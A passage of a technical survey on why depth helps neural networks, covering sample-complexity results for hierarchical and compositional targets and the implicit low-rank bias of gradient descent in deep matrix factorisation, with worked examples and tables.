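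The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent to train deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of the input. These networks had depth L + 1. The number of examples they needed to reduce the test error to a tenth of that of random guessing closely followed n_c · m^L, whatever the number of symbols per level. Networks of depth two needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs just to reduce the error to 70% of that of random guessing. The reported depth-two curves are for L = 2, where an input has only four symbols, so the exponential growth with longer inputs is an extrapolation.

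Cagnetta and colleagues did not fix the parameter count in these comparisons. They widened every network until more width stopped improving the test accuracy, so extra width would not have helped the shallow ones. Weight sharing does not explain the difference either, because fully connected networks deeper than L gave results similar to the convolutional ones.

The formula n_c · m^L gives the number of training examples at which a network can first detect which strings are synonyms. In the example, the rules allow mv = 64 possible pairs for the first two symbols of an input, where v is the number of symbols per level. Within one class, m^L = 512 sequences of choices lead to those pairs, so each pair arises from eight sequences on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from pair to pair, typically by 1/√8, or about 35%, of the average. Some pairs are therefore more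 common in one class than in another. Synonyms have the same frequency as each other in every class, so a network that can measure the frequencies accurately enough can group them.

With P training examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and begin with a given pair. The relative error from random sampling is one divided by the square root of that number. It equals the size of the real variation when

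P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(m·v), or P = n_c·m^L.

Once the network has grouped the synonyms, it can treat each pair as a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. It can then do the same at the next level. As this account predicts, Cagnetta and colleagues found that exchanging synonyms in the input of trained networks stopped changing the activations from the second layer onwards at about the number of training examples where the test error fell. For each higher level of synonyms, the activations stopped changing one layer later.

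Another experiment used rules that made every string equally common in every class. The hierarchy was intact, but deep networks built to match it stayed close to random guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks had failed in a similar way on fractals whose coarse structure did not help predict the label. Deep networks also failed on the original data when trained in the kernel regime, where the weights barely move. For a deep network to generalise well on a compositional target, therefore, the low-level parts of the input must also correlate with the label, and training must change the features the network computes.

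There is less evidence for real data. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimated that a network would need 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and the range is wide.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network with L trained layers can learn the task from about m^L examples, with a small correction to the exponent. Gradient descent trains one layer at a time, and the network groups the symbols into the correct patches from the start. The proof requires the label to correlate with the low-level parts, which it did not in the experiment with equally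 common strings. The network trains only on inputs and labels, whereas in Daniely's 2026 proof for deep networks the learner also receives the correct intermediate results. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples remains a conjecture.

### Gradient descent at depth two and depth three

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied a target for which they could work out how many examples are needed at each depth. The inputs are d independent normal variables. To compute the target, the input is first projected onto d^ε hidden directions, where ε lies between 0 and 1. A polynomial of degree k is applied to each projection, and the results are added to get a number h. The output is g(h) for some function g. In their main example, the polynomial is cubic, g is the hyperbolic tangent (an S-shaped curve), and ε = 1/2, so d = 10,000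 inputs would give 100 hidden directions.

Counting unknowns gives a rough estimate of the number of examples needed. The 100 directions have 10,000 coordinates each, which makes a million unknowns, or d^1.5. A general cubic polynomial in 100 variables also has on the order of a million coefficients. Once a network has found h, it only has to learn the one-dimensional curve g, which takes few examples. A depth-three network can follow these steps, with one layer for each.

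A depth-two network can also find the directions, but it has no second hidden layer in which to compute h, so it must fit the whole output as a polynomial in the 100 measurements. The cubic part takes about a million examples, and the next terms, of degree six, take 100^6. A kernel method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, does not find the directions, so it must fit a polynomial in all 10,000 inputs.

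| Learner | Examples to beat random guessing | For d = 10,000 | Examples for the next improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d² (quadratic part) | 10^8 | d³ (cubic part) |
| Depth two | d^1.5 (terms up to degree three in the measurements) | 10^6 | d³ (degree six) |
| Depth three | d^1.5 (the whole function) | 10^6 | none needed |

Dandi and colleagues proved the result for depth three and argued informally for the limits at depth two. In general, their depth-three network needs slightly more than d^(1+ε) examples to find the directions and d^(kε) to find h. The proof applies to an unusual training procedure. It trains the first layer with multiple gradient steps, each on fresh examples, and rescales every unit's weights to length one after each step. It then reinitialises the second layer and trains it with a single large gradient step. Finally, it fits the last layer by ridge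 regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights.

The single step also uses preconditioning, which rescales the gradient according to the correlations between the first layer's outputs. Without it, the number of examples needed for the second stage rises from d^(kε) to d^(2kε). In the example, the higher number is d³, at which the depth-two network is also expected to make its next improvement. The theorem requires g to have some linear trend and the polynomial to have a quadratic part, so that the first layer receives a usable signal. Another technical condition excludes the hyperbolic tangent itself, although Dandi and colleagues explain how a longer proof could relax it.

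Their simulations used more ordinary training. With a slightly steeper version of the same target, depth-three networks began to learn at around d^1.5 examples and reached a lower test error than the theoretical best for depth two. Networks trained by standard backpropagation, which updates all the layers together, did about as well as those trained one layer at a time. These results suggest that the advantage does not depend on the special procedure, but the simulations used small values of d, where the exponents are hard to measure precisely.

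A follow-up, *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the hidden directions with more complicated features. Its target is a quadratic function of d^ε quadratic functions of the input, which makes it a polynomial of degree four. A kernel method needs about d⁴ examples to learn this target, while a method that recovers one layer after another should need about d^(2+ε). For d = 100 and ε = 1/2, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

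This method builds a large matrix from the examples, weighted by their outputs, and reads the hidden features off the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, without using gradient descent. Tabanelli and colleagues proved parts of the argument for ε below 1/3, but the full prediction depends on an unproved conjecture that these eigenvectors recover the features. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs and ε = 1/2, the error fell when the number of examples was near the predicted d^2.5.

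### Depth that grows with the number of inputs

The theorems about norms and hidden directions concern depths two and three. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a separation between every fixed depth and a depth that grows as log₂ d. Their inputs are strings of d values, each either 1 or −1, with d a power of two. For d = 8, one of their targets is a weighted sum of three levels:

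- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The weights give each level an equal share of the target's total squared size. In the full family, the pairing at each level is arbitrary, and the learner has to discover it.

The deep learner does this level by level. Its first layer forms every product of at most two inputs and fits the coefficients one at a time by gradient descent, setting small ones to zero. The next layer does the same with products of at most two items, drawn from the inputs and the products with nonzero coefficients. For d = 1,024 there are 2^1024 possible products, but each layer tests only about 2.1 million. The number of examples needed is polynomial in d, though the guarantee requires roughly d^10 per layer. Ren, Wang and Lee also showed how to convert the trained model into an ordinary network that is only slightly deeper.

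The proof that fixed-depth networks fail doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computational hardness. It shows that such a network behaves almost like a polynomial of very low degree if its width is polynomial in d, its activation function is smooth and its weight matrices are not too large. At least a third of the target's squared size comes from products of √d or more inputs. Over random inputs, these products are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree, so the network captures almost none of this part of the target, however many examples it has.

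The obstacle to gradient descent that Malach and colleagues found does not apply to these targets, because a shallow network can approximate them slightly. It can represent the sum over pairs, which makes up 1/log₂ d of the total, and the deep learner starts from those pairs.

The theorem applies only to extremely large inputs. At depth three, it covers weight matrices of norm 2, which can at most double a vector's length, only when d exceeds 2^4096. The smoothness condition also excludes ReLU networks, and the limit on the weights is essential. A product of r signs depends only on their sum, which takes r + 1 values, so a ReLU network of depth two can compute it with r hidden units. Each level of the target then takes d units, and a network of depth two can represent the whole target exactly with d log₂ d units, or 10,240 for d = 1,024. The norms of its weight matrices grow with d, so the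 theorem does not rule it out. Gradient descent would probably have difficulty finding this solution, since it would have to identify long products of hidden groups of inputs without first building them from pairs.

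## How depth favours low rank in matrix completion

On compositional targets, a deeper network can represent the target with fewer units, and training may also lead it to a different solution. Matrix completion removes the first of these possible advantages. The learner sees some entries in a large table of numbers and has to predict the others. The standard example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. The known entries are the training examples, and the error on the missing ones is the test error.

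The missing entries can be predicted only if the matrix has some structure, and the usual assumption is that it has low rank. A matrix has rank one if its rows are all multiples of a single row, and rank r if r is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A d×d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom. For a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 that is 975, so a few thousand of its 10,000 entries can be enough to determine the others.

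Any d×d matrix W is a sum of d pieces of rank one,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ,

where the u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The numbers σ are the singular values. None is negative, and the rank is the number of them that are above zero.

The network for this task is a deep linear network, also called a deep matrix factorisation, and has no activation functions. Its output matrix is a product of N weight matrices, W = W_N ⋯ W₁, and gradient descent adjusts these factors to reduce the squared error on the known entries. At depth one, W is the only weight matrix, and the missing entries keep their starting values because the loss does not depend on them. From depth two onwards, each entry of the product shares weights with the other entries in its row and column, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing ones.

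If every hidden layer has at least 100 units, the product can equal any 100×100 matrix, since one factor can be the matrix itself and the others the identity. Adding more layers or units of this kind therefore doesn't expand the set of matrices the network can represent. Any difference in test error must come from training, including the random starting weights and the path of gradient descent.

### Why large singular values grow faster

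Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how the singular values of the product change under gradient flow. They assume that the factors start out balanced, meaning that

W_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1} = W_j W_jᵀ

for every pair of neighbours. Factors that all start as the same multiple of the identity satisfy this exactly, and small random factors satisfy it approximately. Gradient flow then preserves the balance. Balanced factors have the same singular values, in matching directions, so each singular value σ of the product is a product of N equal numbers, one from each factor: σ = s^N.

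Let g be the rate at which the loss rises as σ increases. The effect of one factor's s on σ is proportional to the other N − 1 copies of s, so by the chain rule each copy moves at the speed

ds/dt = −g s^(N−1).

The same N − 1 copies also multiply any change in s on its way to the product. The speed of σ is therefore

dσ/dt = N s^(N−1) · ds/dt = −N g s^(2N−2) = −N g σ^(2−2/N).

The directions u and v may turn during training, but this doesn't alter the formula. A unit vector can only move at right angles to itself, so the turning contributes nothing to the change in σ.

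At depth one, the exponent 2 − 2/N is zero, and a singular value changes at the same speed whatever its size. The exponent is 1 at depth two and approaches 2 as depth increases. From depth two onwards, small singular values therefore change more slowly than large ones, and the relative difference grows with depth. The third column of the table below compares a singular value of 0.01 with one of 1, assuming the same g for both.

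For the last column, two singular values start at one millionth, and g is half as strong for one as for the other. The column gives the size of the one with the weaker g when the other reaches 1.

| Depth | Exponent | Speed of 0.01 relative to 1 | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/100 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/464 | 0.0000078 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1/1000 | 0.0000040 |

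At depth two, both values grow exponentially, and the weaker one grows a thousandfold in the time the stronger one grows a millionfold. At depth three, the stronger one accelerates so sharply that the weaker one never exceeds eight times its starting size, however large the stronger one becomes. At depth four, the limit is four times its starting size.

In matrix completion, g changes during training. A singular value stops growing once increasing it would no longer reduce the error on the known entries, and if some error remains, smaller ones then have time to grow. If a few large singular values are enough to fit the known entries, training can end before the others have grown noticeably.

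This competition between singular values requires several outputs, because with a single output the product matrix is one row and has only one singular value. Arora and colleagues point out that in earlier theorems on linear classifiers with one output, the bias at every depth is towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

### The completion experiments

Arora and colleagues tested depths 2, 3 and 4 on random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Every hidden layer had 100 units. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001 and trained until the loss fell below 10^(−6) or they reached a million steps. They varied the number of known entries in increments of 250 and ran each case from three random starts.

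Depths 2, 3 and 4 all recovered the matrix well when many entries were known. When few were known, depths 3 and 4 had much lower errors than depth 2, but adding a fourth factor made almost no difference. The pattern was the same when each training example was a random weighted sum of all the entries instead of a single entry.

Deeper factorisations trained on 10,000 real film ratings, from a table of 943 viewers and 1,682 films, again ended with fewer substantial singular values. The experiment did not track prediction errors, so it shows that the bias towards low rank occurs on real data, but not that it improves predictions.

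Halving or quartering the size of the initial weights had no visible effect at depth 3 or 4, but it moved the depth-2 solutions towards lower rank. Arora and colleagues allow that depth 2 might match the deeper networks, though only with initial weights far smaller than practitioners normally use.

Part of the measured gap may come from initialisation. A random 100×100 matrix with entries of typical size 0.001 has a largest singular value of about 0.02, so each additional factor makes the initial product at least fifty times smaller. Deeper networks in these experiments therefore started closer to zero. A product of several random matrices also has less even singular values than a single random matrix, even before training.

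A simpler model allows a rough estimate of how much each effect contributes. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, review results for networks whose weight matrices are all diagonal. Such a network learns a vector x of d numbers, each of which is a product of N weights. Suppose that every weight starts at α, and let Q be the smallest sum of entries among the non-negative vectors that fit the data. Gradient flow ends at a fit whose sum exceeds Q by at most the fraction

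log d / log(Q/(dα²)) at depth 2, and

3(d^(1/3) − 1) / (2(Q^(1/3)/α − d^(1/3))) at depth 3.

With d = 100, Q = 1 and α = 0.001, the bound is 50% at depth 2 and about 0.5% at depth 3. The depth-2 network would need an α of about 10^(−183) to match the depth-3 bound. If the depth-3 network starts at α = 0.01, so that both products begin at one millionth, its bound is 5.7%. By this calculation, depth helps even from the same starting product, and a smaller starting product helps further. These are upper limits on the excess, so the actual differences may be smaller.

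### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The bias towards low rank was already known at depth 2. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proposed that training minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Minimising this sum is a standard way to find low-rank matrices, much as minimising a sum of absolute values is used to find vectors with few nonzero entries.

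Gunasekar and colleagues experimented with symmetric 50×50 matrices of the form UUᵀ, with U as wide as the matrix. They trained on 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the entries of a rank-2 target. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights still recovered the target well, and the nuclear norm of its solution was almost the smallest possible. Even with 25 measurements, too few to recover the target, its solutions tended to have a low nuclear norm. They conjectured that as the initial weights and the step size shrink to zero, gradient descent always converges to a fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

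They proved this for measurements that commute. Each measurement corresponds to a matrix of weights on the entries, and two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors. Gradient flow leaves these eigenvectors fixed if it starts from a multiple of the identity, so only the eigenvalues of UUᵀ change. Each eigenvalue is the square of a number that training adjusts, which is the same kind of parameterisation that favoured a small sum of absolute values in the two-parameter example.

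The commutativity condition is very restrictive. Chou and colleagues note that at most d linearly independent d×d matrices can commute with one another, while determining even a rank-one matrix takes at least 2d − 1 measurements. For a 100×100 matrix, these limits are 100 and 199.

Arora and colleagues extended the proof to every depth. For commuting measurements and vanishing initial weights, then, depth does not change which norm the solution minimises. Yet in their completion experiments depth clearly mattered. With few known entries, the factorisations ended with a larger nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank, especially at depth 3. (Effective rank is a continuous version of rank. It divides the singular values by their sum, treats the results as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. Two equal singular values give 2, while 1 and 0.01 give about 1.06.)

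A sum of smaller powers of the singular values approximates rank more closely than the nuclear norm does, but Arora and colleagues showed that replacing the nuclear norm with such a sum doesn't give a general rule for which solution training reaches. They constructed a problem with commuting measurements in which training reaches a solution that minimises the nuclear norm but isn't even a local minimum of any of these sums.

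Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem in which no norm explains the implicit regularisation. The task is to fill in x in the 2×2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The completed matrix has nuclear norm √(x² + 4), so the conjecture would predict x = 0, where both singular values are 1. But the effective rank falls towards 1 as x grows. At x = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, and the effective rank is 1.06.

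If a 2×2 matrix has observed off-diagonal entries of 1 and an observed bottom-right entry of 0, every exact fit has determinant −1. Under balanced gradient flow at depth two or more, the determinant of the product of the layer matrices can't change sign, because a singular value slows to a halt as it approaches zero. About half of random starts have a positive determinant, and in those runs the product of the diagonal entries must stay larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries. As training brings the three observed entries to their target values, the missing entry must therefore grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix then grows without limit too, while the effective rank approaches its minimum.

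Razin and Cohen proved that this happens at any depth of 2 or more whenever the loss goes to zero. Their proof that the loss goes to zero covers only depth 2, starting from a small multiple of the identity, but the loss also approached zero in their experiments with deeper factorisations. The effect strengthened most between depth 2 and depth 3.

Strictly, the conjecture applies only when training converges, and here the missing entry does not converge. Changing the known zero to 0.01 avoids this problem. The determinant argument then implies that any limit with zero loss has x of at least 100, while the fit with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.01.

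A bias towards low rank improves the test error only when the true matrix also has low rank. If it has rank one, x = 100 is the correct answer, but if the true value of x is 0.01, minimising the nuclear norm gives a perfect prediction and gradient descent a very bad one.

### Learning one rank at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, gave an account of depth 2 that describes a procedure instead of a norm. They call it greedy low-rank learning, and it works as follows for symmetric matrices UUᵀ:

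1. Start from the zero matrix and find the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece would reduce the loss fastest.
2. Add a tiny piece in that direction and run gradient descent on matrices of rank at most one until it stops.
3. If the loss could still be lower, add a tiny piece in the best new direction and continue with matrices of rank at most two.
4. Go on raising the limit by one until no further piece would help.

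Gradient descent with no limit on rank behaves like this procedure if it starts close enough to zero. Near zero the gradient barely changes, so each direction grows exponentially at its own rate, and the fastest soon becomes much larger than the others. Once the resulting rank-one matrix has settled, the remaining directions are still tiny and the gradient acting on them is again nearly constant. The fastest-growing of these then becomes large, and the process repeats.

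A matrix with no missing entries allows an exact calculation. Suppose the target has eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and the product starts as σ₀ times the identity. Each eigenvalue of the product then follows

σᵢ(t) = σ₀μᵢ / (σ₀ + (μᵢ − σ₀)e^(−2μᵢt)),

which stays near zero for a while and then climbs quickly to μᵢ. With eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1 and σ₀ = 0.0001, they reach half their final values at times 0.58, 1.08 and 4.6. For most of the time between 1.1 and 4.6, the product is close to a matrix of rank two.

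For general problems, Li and colleagues show that gradient flow and the greedy procedure coincide as the initial weights shrink to zero, under some assumptions, including that the best new direction is unique at every stage. They also refute the nuclear-norm conjecture with a 4×4 matrix for which gradient flow follows the greedy procedure to a fit that does not have the smallest nuclear norm.

For depth 3 or more, they proved that gradient flow from a tiny multiple of the identity follows a deeper version of the greedy procedure, at least early in training. This agreement depends much less on the size of the initial weights than at depth 2, which fits Arora and colleagues' experiments, where smaller weights changed the results at depth 2 but not at depth 3. On this account, factorisations with two and three factors both tend to add one rank at a time, but those with three do so at initial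 weights that people actually use. How far any factorisation lowers the rank also depends on which entries are known and how they are linked through shared rows and columns.

### Depth for accuracy, width for speed

These experiments varied the depth at a fixed width. Yaras, Wang and colleagues varied both in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2026). They trained shallow and deep factorisations of different widths to complete a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 30% of its entries, starting from weights of scale 0.001. The 3,000 known entries are about three times the number of degrees of freedom. The deeper factorisation recovered the matrix more accurately because it overfitted less. With wider layers, training took fewer gradient steps to reach an error of 10^(−10).

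Yaras and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why extra width has so little influence on the solution. It applies to a fully known target of rank r, with factors that start as small multiples of orthogonal matrices. In suitable coordinates, all the learning in each factor takes place in the same 2r×2r block throughout training. The rest of the factor stays a multiple of a fixed orthogonal matrix, and with small initial weights it contributes almost nothing to the product.

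For a 1,000×1,000 target of rank 5 and three factors, the blocks contain 300 numbers in total, compared with three million in the full network. Yaras and colleagues trained only the blocks and obtained nearly the same path for the product in much less time. Finding the right coordinates still requires one gradient of the full-width network, so the extra width can't be dropped entirely. The theorem doesn't cover missing entries, but a modified version of the method gave similar results in matrix completion experiments.

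Chou and colleagues tested how many measurements each depth needs to recover a matrix. Their targets were 20×20 matrices of rank 2, which have 76 degrees of freedom, and each measurement was a random weighted sum of the 400 entries. At depths 3 and 4, recovery became reliable at close to 76 measurements, almost the fewest possible. Depth 2 needed considerably more, though still fewer than 400.

For depth 2, gradient descent from small random weights provably comes close to a d×d target of rank r if the number of random measurements is at least of the order κ⁶r²d, where κ is the ratio of the target's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. The target's degrees of freedom grow only as rd, and Chou and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra factors of r and κ are necessary. No comparable theorem exists for three or more factors, so the evidence that deeper factorisations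 need fewer samples is experimental. The singular-value formula explains this finding but does not prove it.

### What noise does to the low-rank phase

Real tables contain errors, and an exact fit would reproduce them along with the pattern. If every entry is known but noisy, the product eventually converges to the noisy matrix, which usually has full rank. Low rank is then a temporary phase that helps only if training stops in time. Chou and colleagues illustrate the phases with a linear network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The singular values rose more abruptly at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 2, so the phases were easier to tell apart.

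Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that the phase survives a limited amount of noise. They define effective rank differently, as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. Suppose that the true matrix has largest eigenvalue λ₁ and that ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the noise. During the phase of rank L, noise changes the effective rank by at most

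2L‖E‖/λ₁,

apart from an error that small initial weights and a suitable stopping time can keep small. For the matrix with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the best rank-two approximation has an effective rank of 1.5. Noise with ‖E‖ = 0.5 adds an error of at most 0.2.

Their simulations used these three leading eigenvalues in a 20×20 matrix at depth 2. With a step size of 0.005, the formula for σᵢ(t) gives a rank-two phase from roughly step 220 to step 920. With a step size of 0.1, the phases disappeared. More noise made the rank-two phase end sooner, because noise can enlarge the next eigenvalue and larger eigenvalues emerge earlier. If the third eigenvalue rises from 1 to 1.5, it emerges after about 640 steps instead of 920.

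The theorem covers all depths of two or more, but Wang and Chou's analysis of how noise shifts the start and end of the phase covers only depth two. The sharper transitions in deeper factorisations might leave more time to stop before the noise enters, though their simulations do not test this. The extra time would matter most for data like film ratings, which are both noisy and incomplete.

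## Why three factors differ from two in a 2×2 matrix

In the completion experiments, going from two factors to three greatly reduced the error, while a fourth factor made little difference. A 2×2 example shows why. Suppose both diagonal entries are known to be 1 and the other two are hidden. Any two numbers in the hidden positions fit the data. The completed matrix has rank one if those numbers are x and 1/x, for example if all four entries are 1.

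In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) worked out where gradient flow ends in this example at every depth for a family of starting weights. Govind Menon had described the problem as open in 2024.

### Coupled dynamics

At depth two the output matrix is a product AB, and its known entries are

w₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ and w₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂.

With two factors, training splits into two problems with four weights each. The problems share no weights, so progress on one has no effect on the other.

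At depth three, all four entries of the middle matrix appear in the formulas for both w₁₁ and w₂₂. Fitting one of these known entries therefore changes weights that the other depends on.

Shin and Yun turn this difference into a definition. The gradient ∇w of an entry lists how strongly the entry responds to each weight. The training dynamics are decoupled if the known entries can be divided into groups such that

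⟨∇w_ij, ∇w_pq⟩ = 0

at all times, for any two entries from different groups. A small gradient step that corrects one entry then leaves the other unchanged. If no such division exists, the dynamics are coupled.

At depth two, coupling depends on which entries are known. Two known entries in the same column share a column of B, so their training is coupled. Shin and Yun proved that in this case, if the weights in A start small, the rows of A end up nearly parallel, which makes the product nearly rank one. For larger matrices, coupling depends on whether a chain of shared rows and columns links all the known entries. At depth three or more, training is coupled with probability one whichever entries are known, provided the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution such as the normal.

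### Solving the example

Shin and Yun start every factor with α on the diagonal and α/m elsewhere. With α = 0.1 and m = 10, each factor has rows (0.1, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.1). By symmetry, all the factors stay equal and keep this form during training.

A matrix with a on the diagonal and a smaller positive number c elsewhere has singular values p = a + c and q = a − c. At depth L, the product has singular values p^L and q^L, and each known entry is their average. If r is the remaining error, 1 − (p^L + q^L)/2, gradient flow gives

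dp/dt = r p^(L−1) and dq/dt = r q^(L−1).

At depth two, p and q grow in proportion to their size, so their ratio stays at its starting value of 11/9 for any α, and training only multiplies the starting matrix by a constant. The singular values of the product must average 1 and have the ratio 121 to 81, so they are about 1.198 and 0.802.

At depth three, the larger value grows faster even relative to its size. The equations imply that 1/p and 1/q fall at the same speed, so the gap between them never changes:

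1/q − 1/p = (1/α)(1/0.9 − 1/1.1) ≈ 0.202/α.

For α = 0.1, the gap between 1/p and 1/q is 2.02. At the end of training, p is about 1.25, so 1/p is about 0.80 and 1/q is about 2.82. That makes q about 0.355, and the singular values of the product are about 1.955 and 0.045. For α = 0.01, the gap is ten times as large, and the singular values are about 2.000 and 0.0001.

Each hidden entry is half the difference between the singular values, and it also equals 1 minus the smaller one. If the true matrix is all ones, the error on each hidden entry is therefore the smaller singular value, which is 0.802 at depth two and either 0.045 or 0.0001 at depth three.

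A fair comparison between depths has to hold the scale of the starting product, α^L, fixed. With m = 10, the theorem gives these errors on each hidden entry:

| Depth | Starting scale α^L = 0.001 | Starting scale α^L = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.000006 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

The nuclear norm cannot explain these differences, because the singular values sum to 2 in every case, which is the smallest sum possible for a matrix with these diagonal entries.

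The low-rank solution also may not be correct. If the hidden entries are both −1, the true matrix still has rank one. Starting from these positive weights, the depth-three model would then be wrong by almost 2 on each hidden entry, and the depth-two model by only 1.2.

### How far the result extends

The theorem covers larger matrices whose known entries all equal the same positive number and form square blocks along the diagonal. For three or more factors and any fixed, finite m above 1, the stable rank of the solution approaches one as α shrinks to zero. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For a 10×10 matrix with ones on the diagonal, all other entries hidden and m = 100, the two-factor solution has one singular value of 1.19 and nine of 0.98. The three-factor solution with α = 0.01 has one of 9.99 and nine of 0.001.

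Depth has no such effect if every factor starts as a multiple of the identity, a common choice in proofs because it simplifies the equations. The off-diagonal weights then stay at zero, so w₁₁ and w₂₂ again share no active weights. In the 2×2 example, the hidden entries stay at zero and both singular values end at 1 at every depth.

Starting close to the identity also weakens the effect. With m = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the depth-three dynamics are coupled, but the error on each hidden entry is still 0.71. Coupling makes a low-rank solution possible, but α must also be small compared with 1/m.

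For random starting weights, the evidence is experimental. Shin and Yun trained on a 3×3 matrix with ones on the diagonal from 1,000 random starts. Depth-two factorisations usually ended at high rank, and deeper ones reached low rank more often. The effect also appeared in 5×5 matrices with noisy or unequal diagonal entries, which the theorem does not cover.

### Adding data after training

The coupling argument is also relevant to loss of plasticity, the tendency of a trained network to adapt poorly to new data. Shin and Yun trained factorisations on 2,000 entries of a 100×100 matrix of rank 5, then revealed 1,000 more. They compared a warm start, which continues from the trained weights, with a cold start, which trains new weights on all 3,000 entries. At depth two, the warm start ended with a higher rank and a larger error than the cold start. Deeper factorisations had already reached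 lower-rank solutions in the first phase, and continuing from those solutions hurt their performance much less.

In the 2×2 example at depth two, training on the diagonal produces the identity matrix if the factors start as multiples of the identity. Suppose the top-right entry is then revealed to be 0.1. A rank-one matrix would need 10 in the bottom-left corner, but Shin and Yun proved that gradient flow makes that entry negative. They also proved that the stable rank stays above 1.45, and in their experiment it ended at about 1.8.

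The weights are already large at this point and the remaining error is small, so a slight adjustment fits the new entry and training stops near the old high-rank solution. The same can happen even after many entries are revealed. Suppose a depth-two network has learned the diagonal of a rank-one 100×100 matrix in this way, and then receives every entry above the diagonal. If those entries shrink quickly enough with distance from the diagonal, the stable rank of each factor never falls below 94.

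Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, had reported the opposite effect of depth. They trained networks on 1,000 entries of a 100×100 matrix, then raised the number to 1,500 and continued for 30,000 more passes through the data. Compared with training from scratch, a long first phase increased the final error more at depth three than at depth two. It did not affect the error at depth one, where the network never learns the hidden entries.

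Shin and Yun point out that they trained until the loss fell below a threshold, whereas Kleinman and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps. This explanation is plausible because, by the singular-value formula, an unwanted singular value under a constant gradient shrinks exponentially at depth two but only as 1/t³ at depth three. Training for a fixed number of steps could therefore end before the deeper network has removed it.

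The number of known entries may also matter. The 1,000 entries in the first phase barely exceed the 975 degrees of freedom of a rank-5 matrix of this size. In a related experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained depth-three networks on a rank-10 matrix and then on a rank-5 one. The first task did no lasting harm when 3,000 or more entries were known.

Measuring the error relative to training from scratch also puts deeper networks at a disadvantage, because their error from scratch is much lower. In the same pair of tasks with 2,000 entries, the error from scratch was 0.053 at depth two and 0.0001 at depth three. An increase of 0.01 would multiply the first by about 1.2 and the second by about 100.

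### Whether the bias survives other optimisers

All this theory assumes gradient flow, but practitioners usually train large networks with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Adam scales the step for each weight by dividing the average of that weight's recent gradients by their typical size. RMSProp does much the same, but uses the current gradient instead of the average.

Shin and Yun tested five optimisers on a 5×5 matrix with ones on the diagonal, using random starting weights and PyTorch's default settings. With every optimiser, the final rank was high for two factors, but for three or more it fell as the number of factors increased and the starting weights got smaller.

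They also measured the effective rank of the weight matrices in two families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG, trained on small photographs. The average effective rank across layers fell as depth rose from 18 to 101 layers in ResNet and from 11 to 19 in VGG, whether training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam or RMSProp. This is weaker evidence for an implicit bias, because the training included weight decay, which itself favours low rank. The deeper ResNets also use a different type of block, with matrices of different shapes, which can change the average.

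A test on fully connected ReLU networks is closer to the theory. Networks whose hidden layers started as multiples of the identity ended with a higher stable rank than networks that started with random weights. Greater depth lowered the final stable rank of the networks with random starting weights but tended to raise it for those that started from the identity. Shin and Yun suggest that deeper networks have a larger share of identity layers and are therefore closer to decoupled.

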